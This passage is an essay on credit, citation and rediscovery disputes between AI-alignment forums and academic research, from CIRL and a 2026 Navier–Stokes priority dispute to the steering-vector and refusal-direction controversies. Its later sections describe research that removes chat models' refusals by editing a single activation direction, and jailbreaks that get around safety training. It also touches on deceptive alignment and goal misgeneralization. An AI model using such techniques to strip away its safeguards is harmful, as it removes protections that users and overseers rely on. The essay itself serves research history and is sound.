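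People argued on Twitter for five days about what the paper's authors had meant and whether an explanation given in person should count. Nobody disputes who wrote the paper. This was in about 2025, judging by a comment from one participant, Andrew Critch, about the roughly two years since GPT-4 came out in March 2023.

The exchange began when Hadfield-Menell, by then a professor at MIT, told of an economist who had posted theoretical work on LessWrong, met with hostility and given up on alignment. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, asked for a link. Hadfield-Menell wouldn't identify the economist, so nobody could check the story. Habryka guessed that it largely misrepresented what had happened. Hadfield-Menell then offered CIRL as an example that they could discuss in detail.

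According to Hadfield-Menell, CIRL was a language for stating alignment problems precisely and comparing possible solutions, not a solution itself. For about ten years, people from LessWrong came to Hadfield-Menell's lab, and to workshops and conferences, to argue that CIRL didn't solve alignment. Hadfield-Menell already agreed, had explained this in person many times, and felt that critics should have relied on the paper. The complaints went to Hadfield-Menell because Russell was busy and Hadfield-Menell was a graduate student.

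Habryka replied that readers were answering Russell, who had a far larger audience and had presented CIRL as a new framework for developing AI. Habryka thought the original paper was quite measured, but thought it normal to also judge an idea by its authors' books, talks and tweets. Habryka also said that LessWrong had not ignored CIRL, having counted more than 100 posts and at least 500 comments about it and personally spent over 50 hours on it. A quick search turned up no comment by Hadfield-Menell on the site, and Habryka thought one medium-sized post would probably have started the discussion Hadfield-Menell wanted. Hadfield-Menell agreed that no such post existed, and asked why anyone would want to post somewhere they expected a hostile reception.

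Chan, who knew both sides, partly agreed with each. Hadfield-Menell had explained the idea to Chan several times, beginning in about 2017, and Chan regretted never writing it up. When Chan considered drafting something in 2022, it seemed too late. Chan agreed that LessWrong had discussed CIRL a lot but thought much of the discussion was poor, and guessed that the typical commenter hadn't read the paper. Academics had misunderstood CIRL as well. Reviewers had treated papers that offered a framework as though they were proposing an algorithm, and marked them down for it.

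Habryka was right that strangers can't take account of conversations they never heard, and that authors need to correct the record in public when a better-known colleague is saying something different. But Habryka overstated the problem by suggesting that the explanation was written down almost nowhere. Chan pointed to a post by Rohin Shah, another Berkeley researcher, which said plainly that CIRL was not a blueprint for an aligned AI system. Shah also linked to the transcript of an interview in which Hadfield-Menell called CIRL a definition of how a human and a robot can be rational together.

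Russell's public claims don't explain every misreading, either. Hadfield-Menell gave the example of a 2018 workshop paper by Ryan Carey, which presented allowing for errors in the robot's model as a new step. Hadfield-Menell and Smitha Milli had already studied such errors in a paper published in 2017, which Carey cited. If Hadfield-Menell described Carey's paper fairly, this was an ordinary failure to credit prior work.

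Anyone describing CIRL as a language can now cite the 2016 paper for the mathematics and the interview or Shah's post for the interpretation. If Chan had written up the explanation, Chan would by custom have had to name Hadfield-Menell as its source, and offering co-authorship would have been better still. People who hear a good explanation in private are often well placed to publish it, especially when the originator doesn't want to. Hadfield-Menell said that experiences like this dispute also influenced how much he cited LessWrong.

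### Prompts as a private channel

Researchers now also put unpublished ideas into AI systems owned by companies that may be working on the same problems. A dispute in mathematics in September 2026 showed how hard it can be to tell whether an idea has spread this way.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the Millennium Prize problems asks whether a smooth flow can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working in a personal capacity, proved breakdown for the related Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. They used several companies' models, and Buckmaster said they had put all their drafts into OpenAI's coding tool, Codex. OpenAI then announced a proof of breakdown for Navier–Stokes, also with a smooth outside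 force, in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event | Whose account |
|---|---|---|
| 15 August | Buckmaster and Alpöge obtain their Euler result | Buckmaster |
| 28 August | OpenAI begins training a new internal model | OpenAI |
| 1 September | OpenAI hears rumours that two Millennium problems have fallen, and sets its model to work on the open ones | OpenAI |
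| 3 September | Buckmaster emails a mathematician at OpenAI, who asks for details "to avoid competing" | Buckmaster |
| 5 September | OpenAI's AI agents find the Navier–Stokes proof | OpenAI |
| 6 September | Buckmaster and OpenAI staff discuss how to announce the results | Both |

According to Quanta Magazine, the two announcements came 12 hours apart, and Buckmaster's was first. Buckmaster was suspicious because almost nobody else was trying to solve the problem with an outside force. Scientific American reported Buckmaster's allegation that Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI would not say whether the model's training had involved user data. But Buckmaster said, "I am not accusing anyone of anything", and did not claim to know whether OpenAI had used the drafts.

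OpenAI acknowledged that the rumour had prompted its effort, and that it later learned the rumour was about Buckmaster and Alpöge. It denied that its researchers or agents had seen any of the pair's work before it became public. It had given different groups of agents every version of the problem, with and without an outside force. Its Euler result was for the version without one, and it recognised the pair's priority on Euler with an outside force. It thought it unlikely that data from the pair's use of its products, with identifying details removed, had helped to improve its models, but it could not rule this out.

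Smithsonian Magazine's *AI May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* quotes a later, firmer statement that Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months could not possibly have influenced the system, even through training. Those two months include the August breakthrough, but Buckmaster described about a year of work, so the statement doesn't cover any earlier prompts.

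The two sides also disagree about the credit OpenAI offered. OpenAI says it proposed releasing the results together and recognising the pair's priority in a joint announcement. Buckmaster says that one proposal was for Buckmaster alone to write up OpenAI's proof, and that Bubeck twice said he wanted Alpöge removed as an author. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* takes its title from a remark that Buckmaster attributes to the OpenAI side, made after Buckmaster threatened to go public. OpenAI has denied all the allegations, according to another report in Scientific American.

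The similarity between the two projects is weak evidence of a leak, because both relied heavily on a strategy that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had already developed, and OpenAI's agents could read a stored copy of the internet. Buckmaster credited the two mathematicians with the basic idea and said that Martínez-Zoroa deserved a Fields Medal. The rumour was also useful to OpenAI, since people have more reason to attempt a famous problem once they know it has been solved, but there is no convention for crediting a rumour.

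Prompts differ from older private channels because one side holds most of the evidence. Buckmaster can produce dated drafts and emails, but only OpenAI can examine what went into its model. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) asked whether researchers can safely use such tools for unpublished discoveries. Alignment researchers have the same worry because the companies that sell the best models also publish alignment research. Researchers can check whether their account allows the company to train on their prompts, and keep dated copies of their work elsewhere. The copies would prove when they had an idea, but not whether a model had learned it from them.

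## How forums and academia rediscover each other's work

Nobody outside OpenAI could inspect its model for traces of Buckmaster's drafts, but when the earlier and later work are both public, anyone can compare them. People who make the comparison often complain that somebody has "reinvented the wheel". Four questions help to separate the different things this complaint can mean.

1. Is the claim the same? Two projects can study one problem and reach different answers.
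2. Is the evidence the same? A post may propose an experiment that a later paper carries out. The post's author then deserves credit for the idea, and the paper's authors for the result.
3. Could the later author have found the earlier work? Work that uses different words for the idea may be even harder to find than a forum comment.
4. Did the later author know of it? If so, leaving it out is a failure to credit prior work, even if it was an accident. If not, it is rediscovery, and how much blame the author deserves depends on how easy the search would have been.

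The university group in the invented case made the same claim as Ines, with much better evidence. The group didn't know about her comment and could hardly have found it, so it did nothing wrong by not citing her. Tomasz is a harder case because he had read the comment and forgotten who wrote it. Usually only the later authors can say what they knew, so outsiders have to judge from reference lists and from what authors admit when asked.

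### Two communities studying the same models

The best-documented complaints come from interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. Language-processing researchers were publishing analyses of neural networks by 2016. In 2018 they held the first BlackBoxNLP workshop, which quickly became one of the most popular at ACL conferences.

A second community grew up around the phrase "mechanistic interpretability", which Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, introduced in 2020. Olah was working on image models, where researchers usually highlighted the pixels that mattered most to a model's answer. He wanted a name to distinguish this from working out what the model's internal parts compute, which was new in computer vision. But according to Saphra and Wiegreffe, when this community turned to language models in 2021, its goals and methods directly continued work that the older community was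 already doing.

Forum researchers and academics saw little of each other's work. Until mid-2023, most mechanistic interpretability research appeared on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, on Discord and Slack, or at invitation-only workshops, and rarely on arXiv. Some people in alignment opposed publishing it at all because they feared it would help people build dangerous AI. Many language-processing researchers didn't know the forum community existed, and forum authors may have taken their silence for a lack of interest. ACL's old restrictions on preprints also discouraged mechanistic interpretability researchers from submitting to its conferences.

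When mechanistic researchers started publishing at conferences, the older community complained on social media. Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackBoxNLP, wrote that one paper ignored about five years of work, including direct precedents and better baselines. Jacob Andreas, another academic, joked that it was the time of year "when we reinvent probing again". Probing means training a small classifier to read information from a model's internal numbers. Saphra and Wiegreffe sympathise with the older community, but before publishing their history, they discussed it with Olah and Neel Nanda, a leading mechanistic researcher.

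One of their examples is activation patching, which means running a model on one input, replacing some of its internal numbers with those it produced on another input, and seeing whether the answer changes. If it does, the replaced numbers probably carried information the model was using. In a popular 2022 guide, Nanda credited the technique to the ROME paper, published that year. Saphra and Wiegreffe trace its first uses on neural networks to two 2020 papers, one by Jesse Vig and colleagues and the other by Atticus Geiger and colleagues.

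Nanda didn't claim to have invented the technique, so this was a misattribution, not a rediscovery. It moved credit from one group of academics to another, and forum authors gained nothing. People tend to cite the version they learned from, as Roytburg and Miller did with Ngo's post. Newcomers can easily repeat the mistake, because the language model readings in popular guides to mechanistic interpretability often start with work from 2021 or 2022.

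### Stephen Casper's list

In February 2023, Stephen Casper, a safety researcher at MIT, made a similar complaint from inside the alignment community, arguing in a series of forum posts that alignment researchers had reinvented, reframed or renamed several lines of academic work. Readers disputed some of the examples.

| Alignment researchers' term | Academic counterpart, according to Casper | Objection or qualification |
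|---|---|---|
| Polysemanticity and superposition | "Entanglement" | The older papers may not have made the same points or run similar experiments |
| Contrast-consistent search, a way to find signs of truth or falsehood inside a model | Self-supervised probing | Casper called these complaints nitpicks |
| Deceptive alignment | Trojans, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker plants through training data | Deception is harder to define and may not change behaviour as sharply |
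| Reverse-engineering a network's circuits | Program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs | "Reinventing" is far too strong a word for a resemblance |

Casper spent the most time on the first example. A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated things, such as cat faces and cars. Superposition, in which a model stores more concepts than it has dimensions and so the concepts overlap, may explain this. Casper traced the study of "entangled" representations in deep learning to a 2012 paper by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues. A 2016 paper had already used the terms "polysemous" and "superposition" to describe word meanings. In 2017, Olah and colleagues described neurons that detect unrelated features, and in 2020 they called them polysemantic.

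Casper acknowledged that the 2020 article mentioned the entanglement research, but without citing any of it, and that a 2022 paper from the same line of work discussed it much more thoroughly. The researchers evidently knew of the field and at first gave it too little credit. Both early articles appeared in Distill, a peer-reviewed journal rather than a forum, so formal publication didn't prevent the problem.

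One reader asked Casper for a clear case of someone claiming a result as new when it was already in another paper. Casper replied that the missing citations mattered less than the duplicated work and confusion that followed. The reader was right that two papers on the same subject aren't necessarily the same. But Casper's point about names is strong, because a student who searches for "superposition" may never find the papers on entanglement.

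A similar argument arose over "finite factored sets", Scott Garrabrant's mathematical approach to cause and effect. One commenter said that academics in causal representation learning were already asking the same question: how to reason about causes before anyone has chosen the variables. Another replied that Garrabrant had deliberately built on the standard theory, and that the survey offered as prior work described the problem without solving it. Working on the same question gives both sides good reason to read each other's papers, but it doesn't show that either has reinvented anything.

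Sometimes a forum has only renamed an idea. LessWrong users speak of "conservation of expected evidence", which means that you can't expect evidence to push your beliefs in a direction you could have predicted. In symbols, for a hypothesis H and a possible observation E:

P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not E) × P(not E)

This follows from the law of iterated expectations, a standard result in probability. An EA Forum user listed the idea as a possible reinvention because the original LessWrong post never mentioned the law. Another user found it hard to believe that LessWrong had rediscovered the theorem, and thought "rebranding" was a fairer word. Even so, a new name can make the older literature harder to find.

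### Causal scrubbing and causal abstraction

A reader of Casper's series pointed out a closer overlap. In December 2022 Redwood Research, an alignment non-profit, released *Causal Scrubbing*, a forum post by Lawrence Chan and seven co-authors that described a way to test explanations of how a neural network works. By then, Geiger and colleagues at Stanford had been developing a similar method, causal abstraction, for more than two years. According to Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations*, they used an early version in 2020 to study how language models handle negation, then worked out the theory in 2021 and 2022 from earlier proposals by Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern.

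Suppose a network takes three numbers as input, and we think it outputs "yes" whenever the first or second is greater than 3. We also think we know which part of the network checks the first number. Given (5, 0, 7), the network outputs "yes" because of the 5.

Causal scrubbing replaces that part's activity with its activity on another input where the first number is also above 3, such as (8, 1, 4). If our explanation is right, the answer should still be yes. Causal scrubbing also replaces any activity that is irrelevant under the explanation, such as activity that depends only on the third number, with activity from a random input.

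Causal abstraction also allows replacements that should change the answer. If we replace the part's activity with its activity on (2, 6, 1), where the first number is below 3, both checks should fail and the network should answer no. Redwood called its replacements "resampling ablations", and the Stanford group called theirs "interchange interventions".

Experts took some time to agree on how similar the methods were. When a reader of the original post mentioned the Stanford work, one of Redwood's authors called causal scrubbing "a pretty different algorithm". Another researcher called the methods variations on fundamentally the same idea and listed four differences between them, but later corrected the list.

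*A comparison of causal scrubbing, causal abstractions, and related methods* (Jenner, Garriga-Alonso and Zverev, June 2023) showed that causal scrubbing and causal abstraction each accept some explanations that the other rejects. Causal scrubbing can mix more inputs in a single test because it treats every route through the network separately, though the time this takes can grow exponentially with the size of the explanation. But it always accepts an "explanation" that just carries the whole input through every step, since such an explanation permits no replacements. Garriga-Alonso had helped write the original causal scrubbing post, and Geiger gave feedback on the comparison.

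The claims therefore overlapped heavily but were not identical, and the evidence differed. Redwood had tried its method on a small network that checks whether brackets balance and on a two-layer language model. The original post discusses several related methods but not causal abstraction, although the Stanford papers were public and easy to find. This was a failure to credit prior work, as one of the authors readily admitted to Casper's reader, saying they had been "quite familiar" with Geiger's work and had simply forgotten to cite it. From the post alone, an outsider might reasonably have called the method a rediscovery.

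The academics later cited the forum post properly. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025), a journal article, gave causal scrubbing its own subsection, restated the algorithm in the paper's notation and named all eight of the post's authors in the reference. The January 2023 version, *Causal Abstraction for Faithful Model Interpretation*, didn't include causal scrubbing among the methods that the theory covered, but the post was then only about a month old.

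The new subtitle called causal abstraction a foundation for "mechanistic interpretability", a label that Saphra and Wiegreffe say academics increasingly adopted. The two communities have also begun to write together. Casper and Geiger, along with many others, co-wrote *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025).

### Academic papers that followed informal work

Ideas also move from blogs and forums into journals. In October 2007 Eliezer Yudkowsky published *Pascal's Mugging* on the blog Overcoming Bias. In the post, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people if refused, a number far too large to write out in full.

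Yudkowsky worried about an AI that considers a claim more likely the simpler it is to describe, giving each hypothesis a probability of roughly 2^(−K), where K is the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Since a very short program can specify a gigantic number, the size of a threat can grow much faster than its probability shrinks. Absurd threats might then determine everything the AI does. Yudkowsky had no satisfactory answer and invited analytic philosophers to try.

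The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) turned the problem into a three-page dialogue, *Pascal's mugging*, for the journal *Analysis*. The mugger has forgotten to bring a weapon, so he offers Pascal a reward for his wallet instead. Pascal values his wallet at one happy day and puts the chance that the mugger has magic powers and will keep his word at one in 10 quadrillion. The mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion happy days. Pascal's expected gain is 10¹⁸ ÷ 10¹⁶ − 1 = 99 days, so he hands over the wallet. Bostrom left out the theory about program length, making it a general puzzle about maximising expected value.

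Bostrom credited the post, with its web address, in the article's only footnote. He wrote there that various people had recently discussed related scenarios informally and that Yudkowsky had "named the problem". By contrast, the EA Forum wiki entry *Pascal's mugging* credits Yudkowsky's post as the first appearance of both the thought experiment and its name.

The caution in Bostrom's footnote is understandable, since Yudkowsky says in his post that he discussed a variant with Nick Hay, Peter de Blanc and Marcello Herreshoff in the summer of 2006. But the post contains the whole problem, and a reader of the footnote could easily think Yudkowsky supplied only the title. At least two later philosophers have written their own muggings as successors to Bostrom's dialogue, so the journal version became a starting point for academic work.

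Goal misgeneralization happens when an AI system learns a goal that fits its training but is wrong in other situations. In one experiment, a game-playing agent trained to collect a coin at the end of each level learned to run to the end instead, and kept doing so when the coin was somewhere else. Hubinger and four co-authors had already discussed a closely related problem in 2019 under the name "inner alignment", in *Risks from Learned Optimization*, which they released both as a paper and as a series of forum posts.

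The coin experiment comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), by Lauro Langosco and colleagues. The paper cites *Risks from Learned Optimization* and at least three Alignment Forum posts. In one of those posts, from 2019, Matthew Barnett proposed a maze where an agent needs keys to open chests and is rewarded only for opening them. If keys are scarce during training, the agent may learn to value keys for their own sake and keep collecting them when it already has plenty. Langosco and colleagues also tested a version of this. A citation was the right form of credit, since Barnett had suggested the experiment and they supplied the evidence.

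*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), by Rohin Shah and colleagues, then extended the definition to any learning system. It also cited Hubinger's work, but described that work's central concept as one type of goal misgeneralization. Hubinger's team had considered models that search internally for ways to achieve an explicit objective, and Shah's team dropped that assumption. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Bengio and colleagues, cites Shah's team for goal misgeneralization and Hubinger's for the related idea of inner misalignment. Hubinger's team probably kept this credit partly because they had published a paper as well as the posts.

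With both Pascal's mugging and goal misgeneralization, the later authors knew the earlier work and cited it, so neither is strictly a rediscovery. Academics must sometimes reinvent forum ideas without knowing it, but this is hard to document because a paper whose authors never saw a post looks the same as one whose authors saw it and didn't cite it. The known cases therefore probably overstate how often academics credit forum authors.

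### Whether reinvention is a waste of time

Many forum users don't think reinvention is a fault. One LessWrong commenter argued that researchers have to divide their time between reading earlier thinkers and working on the problem, and that it would be absurd to finish all the reading first. This commenter often assumed an idea wasn't new, worked it out anyway, and was grateful when readers pointed them to the earlier source.

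Others saw value in rediscovery itself. Deriving a result may teach someone a reusable method that they might not learn by looking it up. A new description can also help readers who couldn't understand the old one. One commenter noted that mathematicians had reached some of their most important concepts several times from different directions, and thought that this was how people knew the concepts mattered. Merton described a similar pattern of repeated discovery in science.

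Casper accepted that reframing an idea can help but saw no benefit in doing redundant work in isolation. Academics studying entanglement had already produced useful methods for making networks easier to interpret, and Casper thought alignment researchers had produced none of comparable value. Casper had also heard people advise junior researchers to start projects instead of reading much of the literature. The commenter who criticised finite factored sets added that if hundreds of people are already working on your question and you haven't read their work, your answer probably isn't new.

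The defence is convincing for private thinking and for exploratory posts, where a reader can add the missing reference in a comment within hours. It is much weaker for a paper that claims to be original, or for a research programme that will occupy several people for a year. By then the harm from missing earlier work far outweighs the effort of looking for it. Searching is also easier once the idea is clear, because the author knows what an earlier version would have to contain. It is therefore reasonable to develop an idea before searching, as long as the search comes before any claim of priority.

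### What authors can now find with AI

AI search makes differences in vocabulary much less of an obstacle. A keyword search for "superposition" can miss papers on entanglement. An author can now describe the idea to an AI model in plain words, ask who has had it before, and have the model try the terms that neighbouring fields use. Causal abstraction and causal scrubbing would be easy to connect this way, since both involve running a network on one input and inserting activations from another.

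No study seems to have measured how often AI search finds a forum post that anticipated a paper. Judging by Moore and Dunne's findings, it may overlook an old post with an unusual title. Models can also invent references or exaggerate a resemblance, so the author has to open each source and compare its claims with the paper's.

It is now reasonable to expect researchers writing an alignment paper to find a titled LessWrong or Alignment Forum post that plainly states their main idea, though conference rules don't yet require this. Finding Ines's comment would still take luck. Forum authors have less of an excuse for missing academic papers, which have titles, abstracts and database records that an AI model can search in minutes.

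## The dispute over steering vectors and refusal, 2023–2024

In May 2023 and April 2024, Dan Hendrycks commented on two LessWrong posts to complain that they lacked comparisons to academic papers. Both posts were about controlling a language model by changing its internal activations. Hendrycks had co-written the paper that the second post left out, and the word "plagiarism" came up in that discussion. Hendrycks posts on the Alignment Forum as Dan H. Readers can check who wrote most of the comments in the two threads on the forum's user comment pages, *All of Dan H's Comments + Replies*, *All of Andy Arditi's Comments + Replies* and *All of Arthur Conmy's Comments + Replies*.

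### Steering vectors and their dates

A *steering vector* is a direction that researchers add to a model's internal activations to change its behaviour. The activations are the numbers in a model's layers that the logit lens reads. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, describe a very cheap way to get such a vector. They run the model on two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and subtract one list of activations (h) from the other:

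v = h("Love") − h("Hate")

While the model reads a new prompt, they add a multiple of v to its activations at the same layer:

new h = h + c × v

The method requires no training, and the number c sets the strength of the effect. The ordinary model continued "I hate you because" with "you are the most disgusting thing I have ever seen", but with the vector added it continued with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". In GPT-2-XL, the largest GPT-2, adding a vector for weddings at the best layer raised the share of completions mentioning weddings from about 2% to over 90%.

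Turner's team took the term "steering vector" from a 2022 paper by Nishant Subramani and colleagues, who had to search for a new vector for each sentence they wanted the model to produce. In December 2022, Gabriel Ilharco, Ludwig Schmidt and others released *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, which applies similar arithmetic to a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. They trained a model further on some task, subtracted the old weights from the new ones, and then added or subtracted the difference. In June 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues published a method much like Turner's for making models more truthful. In October 2023, Andy Zou, Hendrycks and others introduced "representation engineering", a set of techniques for finding such vectors and using them to read or control a model.

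*Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, a post by Arditi, Obeso and colleagues published on 27 April 2024, reported that a chat model's refusals of harmful requests depend largely on a single direction in its activations. They expanded the post into a paper, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), which covers 13 models and appeared at NeurIPS.

| Date | Work | Form | What it added |
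|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Subramani and colleagues | Paper | Steering vectors, with a separate search for each sentence |
| December 2022 | Ilharco and colleagues | Preprint | Similar arithmetic on weights |
| May 2023 | Turner and colleagues | LessWrong post on GPT-2-XL | Steering vectors computed from two prompts |
| June 2023 | Li and colleagues | Preprint | A similar method, aimed at truthfulness |
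| August 2023 | Turner and colleagues | Preprint | A few systematic tests of the May method |
| October 2023 | Zou and colleagues | Preprint | Representation engineering |
| April 2024 | Arditi and colleagues | LessWrong post | The refusal result |
| June 2024 | Arditi and colleagues | Preprint, then a NeurIPS paper | A fuller account of the refusal result |

### The GPT-2-XL thread

Hendrycks first asked whether "these sorts of posts" could have more thorough sections on related work, since empirical papers usually mention ten or more earlier works. Oliver Habryka of LessWrong counted about ten in the post and thought that was plenty, but admitted to not knowing the literature. Daniel Filan then worked out that they disagreed because an odd break in the formatting had made the section appear to end early, so Hendrycks had seen only two works.

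Hendrycks accepted the correction but made a stronger complaint, that the works after the break were much older and that the task arithmetic paper, which seemed to Hendrycks the closest recent comparison, got one sentence in a footnote. An enthusiastic reader had called the GPT-2-XL post the most impressive concrete achievement in alignment they had seen. Hendrycks asked how well the forum could notice progress that nobody posted there, if academics with no particular interest in existential risk had published a similar idea months earlier.

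Another commenter replied that the two methods were different because task arithmetic needs a lot of training, while activation addition needs no training and very little data. Hendrycks thought this was a good observation but asked whether activation addition performed worse. David Dalrymple, known on the forum as davidad, agreed that a peer reviewer could reasonably ask for a direct comparison, for example at reducing toxic text.

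Habryka pointed out that one of Hendrycks's own papers covered related work in little more than a list, with perhaps half a sentence per paper. Hendrycks answered that the length of a comparison should depend on how similar the works are, which is a sensible rule and more useful than counting references. In another of his papers, comparisons with the two closest methods took up about half the text.

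Another commenter found the post hard to engage with because it was unclear whether it was "basically the same" as the task arithmetic paper, and assumed it was. This commenter also thought LessWrong should worry that only Hendrycks had raised the problem, since other experts had given up commenting after getting responses like Habryka's. Turner replied that the post was very different from that paper and that its related-work appendix cited 14 papers, some in footnotes. Turner had written the appendix with this commenter's earlier complaints about LessWrong posts in mind.

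The commenter then spent about an hour writing a fuller reply, praising the post as far more thorough than nearly everything else on LessWrong and agreeing that Turner had cited most of the relevant research. But the commenter pointed out that researchers had long changed the activations of image models in similar ways, and that others had controlled language models by editing activations or weights. The commenter saw all of this as variations on one idea, and judged that Turner's team had "adapted some well-explored ideas" to a use that interested them. Yet the post called activation additions "a new way of interacting with LLMs", which could mislead readers who didn't know the field.

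This was the strongest criticism in the thread because it concerned what the post claimed to have invented, not how many papers it listed. Saphra and Wiegreffe similarly trace both task vectors and steering vectors to research on arithmetic with word meanings that became popular in 2013. But "modifying activations or weights" covers most ways of changing a model. Getting a usable vector from two prompts was a practical advance over searching for one or retraining the model, even if the general idea was old.

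The authors moved the footnotes into the main text of the appendix, added subheadings, and wrote a paragraph calling task arithmetic a "dual" version of their method. Turner thanked the commenter and expected the criticism to improve the paper. In the paper's October 2024 version, Turner and colleagues credit Subramani in the abstract and sort the main earlier methods in a grid by whether they change weights or activations and by how they find the vector. They also describe 2016 research that made faces in generated images smile. But their toxicity tests omit the comparison that Dalrymple endorsed. They say they left out methods based on further training because they wanted to consider lighter ones.

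Despite that care, the credit later became less precise. In a comment on another subject, Conmy, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, mentioned "Alex Turner who invented the technique with collaborators", which is a broader claim than Turner's own paper makes.

### The refusal thread

The April 2024 post on refusal previewed a forthcoming paper, as its authors said at the top. It included a section headed "Citing this work" but did not mention representation engineering.

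Hendrycks posted the charge in a comment that began "From Andy Zou". Zou wrote that section 6.2 of the representation engineering paper "shows exactly this", and pointed to a demonstration notebook in the paper's code repository. Andy Arditi replied that he and his coauthors had drawn inspiration from the paper, but had read section 6.2 carefully before writing the post and concluded that their findings were distinct.

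| Question | Arditi's account | What Zou or Hendrycks replied |
|---|---|---|
| What did section 6.2 study? | Whether a model recognises harmful requests, and how to make it refuse them more reliably | Strengthening and weakening refusals both rest on the same finding |
| Had the earlier team weakened refusals? | Only in the notebook, for one prompt on one model, and the paper doesn't report it | Yes, in the notebook |
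| How many models did they use? | One in section 6.2 | Another in the notebook, and many more elsewhere in the paper |
| Did the model still write coherently? | Not consistently, when Arditi's team informally tried the older approach | Yes, in both the paper and the notebook |

Arditi had good evidence that section 6.2 was about harmfulness rather than refusal. Zou's team could tell harmful requests from harmless ones with 90% accuracy by reading the model's activations, and the accuracy stayed at 90% when a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around safety training) had made the model comply. The activations still represented harmfulness in those cases, so something else had to explain whether the model refused. Arditi agreed that making a model refuse more often was not new.

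Zou's next reply, again posted by Hendrycks, was harsher. Zou wrote that knowingly leaving out the most closely related experiments was "generally considered plagiarism or citation misconduct", though the norms for a blog post were weaker. Hendrycks noted that the wording was lightly edited. A later addition to the comment said that the lead author had discussed the earlier paper with Zou months before, and that a senior member of the team had discussed it with Hendrycks. It also said that the comment's score had quickly dropped to −18 because people were voting it down in retaliation.

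On 29 April, two days after publication, the authors added a related-work section and removed the "Citing this work" section, to make clear that the post was an informal write-up and not an academic work. Arditi apologised and took responsibility for the omission, and said the team had always planned to cite representation engineering in the paper, but still denied that the work was "exactly the same".

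The dispute then spread to an edit of Zou's first comment. Zou had added "This should be cited" to the end after Arditi replied. On 30 April, Arditi added a note explaining why the reply dealt only with the charge of duplication. Conmy thought Zou's edit was in bad faith because it made an accusation look like a request for a citation. Whatever Zou's motive, a reader who missed the note would think Arditi had ignored a reasonable request.

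Conmy, who disclosed being acquainted with all the post's authors, thought that Hendrycks and Zou had improved the post and deserved thanks, and that the original treatment of credit had been poor. But the accusation of plagiarism seemed wrong to Conmy, because changing an experiment and scaling it up to larger models is valuable original work.

Conmy's assessment holds up well. By the four-question test for rediscovery, the claims overlapped, the evidence differed, and the later authors knew the earlier paper. They failed to credit prior work but did not duplicate it. Their careful reading of section 6.2 makes copying less plausible, because they were checking for differences, but it also means they couldn't claim ignorance when they left the paper out.

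Neel Nanda, one of the post's authors, agreed on X that representation engineering was highly relevant and promised to cite it. Hendrycks's side said this would resolve the matter if the citation was fair. The paper cites both representation engineering and Turner's preprint as established work on such directions.

### An earlier forum post

Nina Panickssery, who then published as Nina Rimsky, brought up an Alignment Forum post that neither side had mentioned. Panickssery had written it about using activation steering to get past refusals, and believed it was the earliest work of its kind on chat models. The method damaged the model's writing too much to be useful. Panickssery thought the new post went beyond both that attempt and representation engineering, because its method removed refusals much more completely with less harm to the model and was tested on many models. Hendrycks called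 this inaccurate and listed parts of the representation engineering paper that covered similar ground. Panickssery checked the paper again, could not find one of the techniques, and asked whether Zou's team had tried the others on this problem.

If Panickssery was right about the date, Zou's team doesn't have priority for weakening refusals, whether or not informal work counts. Hendrycks had said in 2023 that people usually decide priority by when a full-length paper appears on arXiv. The notebook doesn't count by that standard, because its result never appeared in the paper. If informal work does count, Panickssery's forum post came before the notebook. Zou's team could still expect a citation for closely related research.

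None of the main commenters was disinterested. Panickssery said truthfully that they were not in the research group, but the authors had already thanked Panickssery and Daniel Paleka for reviewing the post. When the paper went online seven weeks later, both were co-authors, presumably because they had done more work on it by then. Hendrycks's team could be similarly generous with authorship. When two readers, Marks and Patel, pointed out a neater version of a formula in another of its papers, Hendrycks said the team was happy to make them authors.

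Representation Engineering had also drawn complaints about missing citations. In 2023 Yonatan Belinkov criticised it for ignoring about five years of research. In a post that Saphra and Wiegreffe quote, he tagged Zou and Hendrycks, called their work important, and then listed what was wrong with it. Hendrycks had made much the same complaint about Turner's post five months before the paper came out. His criticism of the forum was still reasonable, but Belinkov's shows that a full-length academic paper can have the same fault.

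### Whether a post that asks for citations must cite others

Panickssery agreed that representation engineering belonged in the paper's related-work section, but thought people should be free to post research updates without a complete review of the literature. Hendrycks accepted this as long as the authors didn't expect anyone to cite the post. In Hendrycks's view, authors can't present a post as academic work while ignoring related research, and shouldn't expect others to treat it as related work if they don't cover related work themselves.

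Hendrycks was right that authors should tell readers about the closest earlier work. A heading like "Citing this work" suggests that a post adds something new to the literature, and most forum readers can't judge how much it adds without help. The original refusal post discussed some earlier research, but mostly on less similar topics, such as removing a model's safeguards by training it further. Hendrycks thought this made the advance look larger than it was. A short paragraph on the closest work would have prevented that, and the authors wrote one within two days of being asked.

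A post's lack of citations doesn't excuse later researchers from citing it. Ines's comment proposing the rival test has no references, but Tomasz still owed her credit for the idea. Conferences base the duty to cite on relevance and influence, and none makes an exception for earlier work with a poor bibliography. Representation engineering is an even better example. If authors who neglected earlier research lost their own claim to citations, Belinkov's complaint would have excused Arditi's team from citing Zou and Hendrycks.

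So the principle should apply only to people who ask for citations, and shouldn't excuse anyone else from giving them. Removing "Citing this work" was decent and made the post's status clearer. But anyone who used the refusal result in May 2024 still had to cite the post, because the paper didn't exist yet.

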